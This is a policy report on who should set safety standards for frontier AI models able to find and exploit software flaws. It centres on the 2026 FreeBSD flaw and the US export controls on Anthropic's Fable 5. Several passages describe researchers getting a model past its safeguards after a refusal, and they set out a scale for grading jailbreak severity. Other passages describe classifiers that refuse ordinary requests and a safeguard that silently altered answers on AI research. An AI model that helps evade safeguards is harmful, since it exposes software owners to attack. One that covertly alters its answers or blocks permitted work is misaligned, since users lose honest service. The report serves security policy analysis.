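# Who should set safety standards for AI models that can carry out cyberattacks

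## What a safety standard for a cyber-capable model has to decide

A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find or exploit flaws in software well enough to matter to real attackers and defenders. The models in dispute are frontier models, general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced of their time. This ability grew out of their skill at writing software. In April 2026 the US developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in Anthropic's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, that the company had not trained it specifically to do this.

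Anthropic gave the model only to chosen organisations, through Project Glasswing. Its rival OpenAI offered GPT-5.5, a model of similar ability, to any customer, with limits built into the product to prevent misuse (Uren, 2026, *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*). Each company decided for itself how to release its model, and within weeks there was an open dispute over whether companies should keep making that decision.

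Models had been gaining these abilities for some time. Meserole (2026), head of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that researchers at Berkeley had already used the leading models of spring 2025 to find 15 previously unknown flaws in public code.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

FreeBSD is a free operating system used mostly on servers. In November 2008, its developers added code that helps a file server check who is connecting to it. The code copied part of each incoming message into a reserved block of memory without checking that it would fit, so anyone who sent a long enough message could overwrite the memory next to that block and take over the machine.

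The flaw had been in FreeBSD's code for more than seventeen years when Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, found it with Claude. He reported it on 19 March 2026, according to *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, Anthropic's public record of the case. Until then it was a zero-day, meaning that the software's maintainers didn't know about it and so had no fix. Carlini had checked the finding by hand and told the maintainers he was "like 99% sure" but still uneasy, because somebody should have caught such an obvious flaw long before.

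A flaw becomes an attack only when someone writes an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses the flaw to make a system do what an attacker wants. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote one for FreeBSD with no human help after the first request. The exploit was also useful for defence, because it proved that FreeBSD's usual protections did not apply in this case. From reading the source code alone, the team might have assumed that those protections would stop the attack. Security work is often dual use, meaning that the same search, and often the same code, helps both those who repair a system and those who break into it.

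Those who reported the flaw and those who maintain the software describe its severity a little differently. Carlini and colleagues write that an attacker anywhere on the internet could use it without logging in. The maintainers agree in one paragraph of their notice, the FreeBSD Project's *FreeBSD Security Advisory FreeBSD-SA-26:08.rpcsec_gss* (2026), but describe the attacker as "an authenticated user" in the next. They also write that the operating system's core is at risk only on machines that have loaded a particular component, which Carlini's report to them calls non-standard. Rating the severity of even a single flaw in public code therefore takes some judgement.

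The FreeBSD Project published its fix on 26 March, a week after the report, but each server's owner still had to install the update and restart the machine, and the project had no workaround to offer. The patch gap is the time between the publication of a fix and its installation on the systems that need it. This gap is dangerous because the fix reveals the flaw. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, also from Anthropic, explain that attackers compare the old code with the new and work backwards from what changed. According to the timeline in *MAD Bugs*, by the security firm Calif, the firm's researchers asked Claude for a FreeBSD exploit at 9:45 a.m. on 29 March, three days after the notice, and had a working one by 5 p.m.

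Few organisations install fixes at that speed. Xiao and colleagues use Microsoft's managed update service for Windows as an example of fast patching. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the machines in a fleet, and forces a restart only on day 11. Organisations in general do much worse. US officials quoted by CyberScoop, citing Verizon's annual report on data breaches, said organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on the government's list of those under known attack in 2025. The median time to full repair was 43 days.

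### What a developer can put around a model

A safeguard is any measure that limits misuse of a model. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests. It can also add classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that scan requests and answers and block those they rate as dangerous. It can monitor use by searching records afterward for suspicious patterns. Finally, it can restrict the release by giving the model only to trusted partners, either before the public gets it or instead of the public.

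Developers combine these measures, and the combination matters as much as the model. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with the company's strongest safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 as the version with fewer safeguards, for a small number of partners working on defence. OpenAI, by contrast, loosens GPT-5.5's limits for security workers who run into them and prove their identity, Uren writes.

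Dual use makes all of this difficult, because a request to look for security holes in a program reads the same whether it comes from the program's owner or from a thief. Anthropic therefore has its classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and it admits that users have requests for ordinary work refused as a result.

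A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Anthropic concedes that probably no model can be made fully jailbreak-proof, and it classifies jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer from inside the safety margin, where little harm is likely. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

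As of June, there was no agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, how easily others could obtain it, and how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, which is called capability gain. Capability gain is the most open to argument. A jailbreak of a new model adds little if an older model will give the same help to anyone who asks, but someone has to choose the older models and run the comparison. A developer grading jailbreaks of its own product has an interest in low scores.

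Most of these measures also depend on the developer running the model on computers it controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters, so anyone can run it without classifiers or monitoring and alter it to remove the refusals. No one can withdraw the model once it is published.

### The bodies that could decide

The developers are the companies that train the models. Six of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum. METR is an independent research group that measures what AI models can do on their own and reviews developers' safety claims. The UK AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests advanced models, including GPT-5.5.

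In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with their developers. According to Kertai and Castro's *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute under the Biden administration, and the Trump administration renamed it and gave it new priorities. The National Security Agency (NSA) both spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal systems and helps the operators of power, water and other essential services. The Commerce Department houses CAISI and also administers export controls, which have a very different history from software testing.

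### Five decisions about one model

Suppose a US company plans to sell a new general-purpose model, Model K, mainly to programmers. In the company's own trials, Model K finds two dozen previously unknown flaws in a widely used email server and writes working exploits for five of them. The company wants to release it next month. A safety standard has to decide whether it covers Model K, what testing to require, which safeguards are enough, who gets access first, and who can stop or reverse the release.

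A standard has to decide **which models it covers**. The company could apply its own threshold, as the large developers do now, but the thresholds collected in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) suggest that the results would vary. Amazon's threshold is whether a model would help a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation, and Model K probably crosses it. Google DeepMind's is whether the help is enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", and five exploits for an email server are not enough to show whether Model K crosses that one.

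The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant" leave each developer to use its own judgement. It also notes that the thresholds mostly concern attackers with little skill and generally leave out the well-funded professionals who could do the most damage. A security agency would presumably start with the professionals. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), now makes the NSA's director responsible for setting a threshold. A legislature might prefer to base a threshold on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger.

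**Who tests the model and what they test.** The company's staff, CAISI, the UK institute or METR could run the tests. They would also have to agree on what to test. One team might switch off Model K's safeguards to measure its raw skill, while another might leave them on and try to jailbreak the product. Both teams would be right even if only the first found the model alarming. In their frameworks, most developers consider whether a model would let a novice carry out a sophisticated attack and whether it could run an entire attack alone. Neither is easy to measure. Meserole told Congress that many models now score so high on the public tests that the results no longer separate them.

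A standard has to decide **which safeguards are enough**. Suppose Model K's classifiers block 99 of every 100 requests for an exploit, but also block one in ten requests for ordinary debugging. The company loses customers over the blocked debugging requests, while everyone else bears the risk from the exploit requests that get through. The company might call that balance acceptable. An outside auditor might first want proof that the answers that get through don't make attackers more capable. A regulator might require a specific block rate, though attackers could send the same request a thousand times.

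**Who gets access first.** If the company decided alone, it might choose large software makers, since they can repair the most code, or its best customers. CISA might prioritize local utilities and rural hospitals. A national security agency might want the model before any of them. The company and the government already share this choice. Uren cites a Wall Street Journal report from the spring that the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to open Mythos Preview to another 70 companies.

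**Who can stop or reverse a release.** The company can hold Model K back, or switch it off later if it runs the model itself, but nobody can reverse the release if the company publishes the parameters. The Commerce Department might use export controls, as the government did against Anthropic's models in June 2026. Legislators could require a government licence before any release, or let an agency ask a court to block a release. METR could publish a damning evaluation, but would depend on others to act on it.

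The five powers can be split among different bodies. The NSA could set the threshold, METR could run the tests, and the company could decide the rest. Alternatively, Congress could set the threshold in law and leave the testing to CAISI.

### From the first fix to the return of Fable 5

The main events fell between March and July 2026:

- **26 March:** The FreeBSD Project publishes its fix for the flaw that Carlini found with Claude.
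- **7 April:** Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to the partners in Project Glasswing.
- **30 April:** The UK AI Security Institute publishes its evaluation of GPT-5.5's cyber abilities.
- **5 May:** CAISI announces testing agreements with three more developers, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.
- **2 June:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
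- **9 June:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners.
- **10 June:** CISA (2026) orders federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws faster.
- **12 June:** The US government applies export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspends both for all users.
- **26 June:** The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
- **30 June:** The government lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day.

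OpenAI did not escape either: DW reported a request that it limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

Views on who should set the standards fall into five groups. The first would leave standards to the developers, who know their models best and can change a safeguard overnight. The second wants national security agencies to test the strongest models before release, partly by classified methods. The third wants legislation with published rules and a power to block releases. The fourth would rely on independent auditors, perhaps under a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. The fifth opposes any control over releases and would focus on repairing software faster.

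## How the US government restricted Anthropic and OpenAI models in June 2026

All five groups base their arguments on the same events. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, and they stayed off for 18 days. Two weeks later OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 from the general public because the White House asked it to. Neither step relied on a law written for AI models. The main letters and the companies' statements are now public, but accounts of the phone calls behind them come mostly from unnamed people with an interest in how the story is told.

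### The earlier quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic and the government were already in court when Fable 5 came out. The Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic had wanted the contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that when the talks failed, the administration told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". The label, which no US business had received before, bars the armed forces from using the models and contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls it legally dubious in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

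Relations seemed to improve in April, when Anthropic consulted US security agencies about who should get Mythos Preview, but worsened again over the list of partners. According to a Washington Post story that Herrera and Nolan summarise, the administration approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. If so, the later jailbreak triggered the controls but was only part of the cause. The story relies on anonymous sources, and Gizmodo points out that Jeff Bezos owns the Post and is also executive chairman of Amazon, which reported the jailbreak.

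### From release to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

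Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a way around some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the frontier models, including those from other developers. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

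Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that on a 1 p.m. call the administration gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models but no details of the threat. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, POLITICO, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the government had acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware). The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was easy to reach, but they agree that the government asked Anthropic to withdraw the models and that Anthropic had not done so when the letter came.

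President Trump approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Effective immediately, it required the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic faced civil and criminal penalties for failing to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

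Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted it. That reading fits what one official told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June: the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. In the letter, Lutnick instead cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported from the Reuters wire.

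### How the controls ended

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. The government made its first concession on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for trusted partners to use Mythos 5 and attached a list of more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. He did not mention Fable 5. So the model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense only if the government was relying on who the users were rather than on what the model would refuse to do.

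Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Fable 5 returned the next day. As conditions, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw and DW summarised. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

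Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments. It promised government testers earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued work that had begun nearly two years earlier. But the promises, which Anthropic made to get two models back, also covered models it had not yet built.

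### OpenAI's turn

On 25 June, the day before the first concession to Anthropic, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The US government had never before asked a US developer to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

OpenAI opened a preview the next day to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each of them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* cites a report by The Information that the administration wanted US intelligence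 agencies to have time to spot threats before criminals and hostile governments got the model. It was unclear what a customer had to show to qualify.

The model did not require the strictest treatment under OpenAI's own standard. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the strongest version, Sol, found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. However, it was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploitation skill while producing about a third as much text. OpenAI accepted the delay as the quickest route to a wide release but objected to making such delays routine, because the process kept the best tools from defenders and others.

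CAISI then ran more tests, with OpenAI's engineers on hand in Washington. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had the go-ahead to release the model (*Scoop*, 2026), and it went on general release two days later. A White House official disputed the source's account, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing "rest entirely with the companies".

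That is hard to reconcile with what Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee later that month. Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the Commerce Department. He warned that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any developer that ignores the voluntary route (S&P Global, 2026). After seeing a competitor lose its two best models overnight, a company will probably not feel free to decline a request.

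Punishment may not fully explain the government's controls on Anthropic, because the administration also slowed OpenAI, which had no similar history with the Pentagon. Still, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls on Anthropic as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out, and the two companies were treated differently. OpenAI got a request before its launch and a phased release, while Anthropic got a recall and, by its own account, 90 minutes' notice. An official told Axios in June that no other model yet passed the bar that Mythos had set, which would explain part of the difference. Real alarm and old hostility could both have played a role, and no public evidence shows how much each mattered.

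### What the Amazon report showed

Amazon's report isn't public, but Katie Moussouris read a copy that Anthropic gave her. She founded the security firm Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used public code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. She considers the requests that worked ordinary defensive work and denies that they bypassed anything. She thinks a developer could not block them without making the model worse at repairing software.

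One detail in her account also helps the other side. Fable 5 refused the researchers' first request, but they still got what Anthropic's safeguards were built to stop. Anthropic accepts the word "bypass" and classes the finding as a minor jailbreak that got no further than its safety margin. By contrast, Sacks, as quoted by Rozenshtein, described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

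Anthropic's main defence is that other models could do what Fable 5 did. It tested other models on the flaws in the report and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic first mentioned the exploit code in its account of 30 June. Its statement of 12 June had mentioned only the discovery of minor, already known flaws.

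Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large stake in the result. Moussouris agrees with the general point, but she is one reader, and Anthropic chose her. Many other security experts signed an open letter against the controls, but Moussouris writes that they had not read the report. Their signatures are therefore evidence about the value of such models to defenders, not about this finding. If a weak model can produce the same output, the examples were easy, and even better testing of them wouldn't show how far a determined attacker could have pushed the same method on harder targets. Anthropic states that the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and the government has published nothing that contradicts this.

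The public evidence therefore suggests that Amazon found a real gap in Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody has shown that the gap let the model produce anything dangerous.

### Who examined the evidence

Unnamed officials say the NSA did take part. One White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials checked Amazon's findings with the agency and felt they had "proof". *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), another press report, reports that the NSA replied that Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away. That claim goes much further than anything Moussouris or Anthropic found in Amazon's report. If Jassy's call on Thursday prompted the review, the NSA had about a day for it. The agency may also have already favoured controls.

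CAISI's role before the letter is less clear. Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was the job of CAISI, elsewhere in the department. S&P Global's account of the hearing mentions no particular CAISI study. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and said that no such review was needed. The only public CAISI finding comes through Anthropic, which writes that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's report is fair, the government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards, even though the government had treated problems with them as an emergency.

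Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* offered a further explanation the weekend after the shutdown. It reported worries that a group linked to China had obtained Mythos, but could not establish which group, how it had obtained the model or how the White House knew. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the account had a single source and that Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

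Later reports give a less dramatic account. They say officials suspected a South Korean telecoms company, one of Anthropic's approved partners, of ties to China. Some named SK Telecom, which denied any link. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked Anthropic weeks earlier to cut off a global telecoms firm, and that it quickly did. The firm must have had access to the older Mythos Preview, since Anthropic was still only testing Mythos 5, and Lutnick's letter did not restrict Mythos Preview. The Korean case may explain why officials no longer trusted Anthropic, but not why they acted against these two models on that Friday.

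### What "export" could mean for a model on a server

US export law developed around things that cross borders, such as machines, software and technical documents. BIS rules require a licence to send certain items to certain places or people. They also treat revealing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". BIS normally publishes a rule and takes comments, but it can act faster by sending an individual company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. It has used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

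Lutnick's letter was of this kind. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns a short list of countries, including China and Russia, while the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries. Lutnick did not explain how the models would be used for military intelligence.

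The harder problem is identifying what is being exported. If an engineer in Berlin types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer, the model runs only on Anthropic's computers. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the law might be controlling.

The first candidate is the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could run a copy of the model. The weights fit the law best because they are technology that somebody could steal or send abroad. But the Berlin engineer never receives them, and a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including some of the people needed to repair the safeguards. In May 2025, the Trump administration also repealed a Biden-era rule that had put weights on the list of controlled items.

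The export rules could also cover the models' answers. The rules count information as "technology" if someone needs it to develop or use a controlled item, and some attack software is controlled. An answer that helped the engineer build such software might therefore qualify. But most answers have nothing to do with attacks, and Lutnick named the two models in his letter and no category of answer.

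In practice, the letter restricted access to the models, and the legal basis for doing so is weakest. The deemed-export rule requires a "release" of technology. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

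The government could reply that access to a model might still give away the technology. A user who asks enough questions can train a copycat model on the answers, a method called distillation. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, too, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs.

Legal opinions on the order vary. Before the letter was public, Rozenshtein called its legal basis "plausible", while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said it was on "very shaky legal ground". A lawsuit might have settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer that lost access, sued on 23 June and asked the court to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026), but dropped the suit once the models were available again, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls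 in Law360*.

### The case for acting within a day

The government had a stronger case than its letter presented. Anthropic had told the public that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release. Fable 5 was one of those models with safeguards added, so public safety depended on the safeguards, and within three days American researchers had found a way past them. CyberScoop reports that officials concluded foreign adversaries could do the same. Anthropic had also admitted that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

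Restricting a model by mistake was also easier to undo than leaving it available by mistake. A company can switch a hosted model back on after two weeks, but a government can't take back knowledge that has reached an enemy, and by the time it has proof of the danger, it may be too late to act. Hoefer, who is critical of how the government proceeded, thinks this argument is "harder to dismiss than its critics admit".

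The discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards is a much stronger reason to suspend Fable 5 than to suspend Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to chosen defenders, so the discovery showed little about that model. Suspending it also stopped those defenders from using it to find flaws in their own systems.

Hoefer also points out that the government never openly chose between two approaches. It could control a model only when the model gives an adversary something that isn't available elsewhere, or it could control any model with a dangerous ability, whatever else is on the market. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is a strong defence under the first approach but irrelevant under the second. Officials seem to have used both. They spared other companies' models because only Mythos passed the threshold, but they dismissed Anthropic's evidence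 that the output in question fell below it. Hoefer adds that the second approach is easier to administer, because the first requires officials to know what every other model in the world can do.

Critics object less to the power itself than to how the government used it. Transformer, which favours government oversight of dangerous models, calls the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that Congress sets out in law. On 18 June four members of the House from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). They asked who had evaluated the model, whether others had the same abilities, what would get the controls lifted and who would decide. A company trying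 to comply would have needed the same answers before launch. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that such rapid policy changes confuse markets and put off investors.

Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Speed matters when a threat is new, and writing a rule can take longer than a generation of models lasts. But an emergency power can allow fast action and still include a stated threshold, a deadline for review and a duty to show the company the evidence. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence before the shutdown.

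### Five decisions without an agreed rule

When Lutnick signed the letter, there was no agreed rule for any of the five decisions that a safety standard requires. The President had told the NSA's director only ten days earlier to set a threshold for which models to cover, and the administration was still building the framework in late June. The working test was an official's remark that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration.

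Testing was further along, because CAISI already had agreements with developers and people who knew how to test models. But Hoefer notes that there was no published link between test results and consequences. A developer could pass weeks of government testing, as Anthropic believed it had, and still have its model restricted in an afternoon.

Officials and Anthropic judged safeguards by different standards. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that no one could bypass, which no developer knows how to build, while Anthropic thought narrow jailbreaks were tolerable if it caught them quickly. They settled on a classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak method more than 99% of the time. Neither side has explained why that was enough, and the industry had only begun to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

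First access was limited to a list of more than 100 institutions for Mythos 5 and a list of about 20 companies for GPT-5.6, with no published criteria for either list. The power to stop a release had the strongest legal basis, since Commerce could at least cite a statute. But Congress had passed that statute in 2018 to control exports, and the President's order of 2 June had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models.

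## The case for developers setting their own standards

People who would leave safety standards to developers argue that the company that trains a model is the first to learn what it can do. They also argue that the company can repair a safeguard faster than a government can write a rule, and can give the model to defenders before attackers have anything similar. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, White House officials had known about the reported jailbreak for about a day. Anthropic, by contrast, had trained the model, had doubled the team working on its safeguards in the month before launch, and could change those safeguards without asking anyone.

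### Knowing first and acting first

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra supports the first part of the argument. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company disclosed that it could not rule out its own highest cyber rating for Astra, then unreleased. The warning came from internal tests, and in response OpenAI tightened its handling of the model and tested its safeguards harder. OpenAI released Astra to customers about three weeks later.

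Public tests were of little use by then. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI built its own test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. All 20 had become public between June and August 2026, presumably too late for the model to have learned the answers in training. A government laboratory could build a similar test, but the developer would have to hand over the model first.

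There is good evidence that developers can change their safeguards quickly, though it sometimes takes weeks rather than days. At launch, some of Fable 5's safeguards altered its answers to questions about AI research without telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticised this on the day of the release, and within two days Anthropic had switched to a classifier like the ones it uses in other areas. The new classifier for the jailbreak that Amazon reported took about two weeks. No legislature could have acted as quickly in either case. But Anthropic had also been free to put a hidden safeguard into a product it sold to the public, and Interconnects wrote that the quick correction did not fully restore trust.

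Giving defenders a head start matters most if a developer's lead is temporary. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that many other developers would have models as strong as Mythos within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards. If that is right, keeping Mythos from the public forever would achieve little, but a few months of early access would let the owners of important software repair it before those models arrive. Glasswing's partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Meserole made the same case to Congress, calling early access for defenders one of the most effective responses available.

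### How a company sets its own threshold

In a company safety framework, a developer states publicly which abilities it considers dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do once a model has them. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum have published a framework that covers cyberattacks, and in February 2026 the Forum described how its members put these frameworks into practice.

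The developer starts by choosing a possible disaster, such as a repeat of NotPetya, the malware that crippled companies around the world in 2017. It then lists the steps an attacker would have to take: pick a target, find a way in, move through the network and cause the damage. Most attackers fail at some step because they lack skill, time or money, and the developer tries to work out whether a model would get them past it. If the hard step is finding unknown flaws, the threshold becomes the ability to find them. Developers often test a model for that ability before adding safeguards, test it again with the safeguards on, and repeat the tests close to release.

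Most Forum members base their thresholds on what a model can do, because they can test that. Thresholds based on risk would be closer to what the public cares about, but they would require estimating the probability of an attack that has never happened. Even for thresholds based on abilities, the Forum admits that nobody knows which combination of test results proves that a model has crossed one.

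The thresholds differ in ways that could change a decision. OpenAI rates a model Critical, its top level, if the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, all without human help. A model is also rated Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. Meta's closest equivalent, as of January 2026, was automatically finding and reliably exploiting critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them".

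Suppose a model can break into every major browser, and its developer spends three months helping the browser makers repair the flaws it finds. OpenAI would still have to rate that model Critical, because its abilities haven't changed. Meta could argue that the model no longer crosses the threshold, because the flaws have been repaired. Meta's wording is closer to the actual danger, but applying it requires knowing how fast other companies repair their software. Microsoft's top level also covers helping a well-funded expert find new ways to attack hardened targets, which most frameworks leave out.

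OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 as the first model it had rated Critical, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the rating led the company to isolate the model more strictly, encrypt saved copies of it and add monitoring. In practice, the rating set conditions on how OpenAI could release Astra but did not prevent its release.

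The most obvious objection is that OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests, chose the protections and decided that they were good enough. It published the details of its assessment on 1 September, which gave outsiders two days to find a mistake before launch. In its favour, OpenAI gave its own product its highest danger rating, which a company determined to hide the risk would not have done, although the rating also advertises a very capable model. The Forum, which the developers fund, partly agrees with the objection. It writes that companies can be open about their thresholds and how they apply them, but that deciding how much risk is acceptable requires input from security experts, policymakers and others.

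### Who gets a model with fewer safeguards

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. Anthropic looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of the new partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each one also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme, but in May Anthropic began letting them share these with regulators, industry bodies and the public, according to Quartz (2026).

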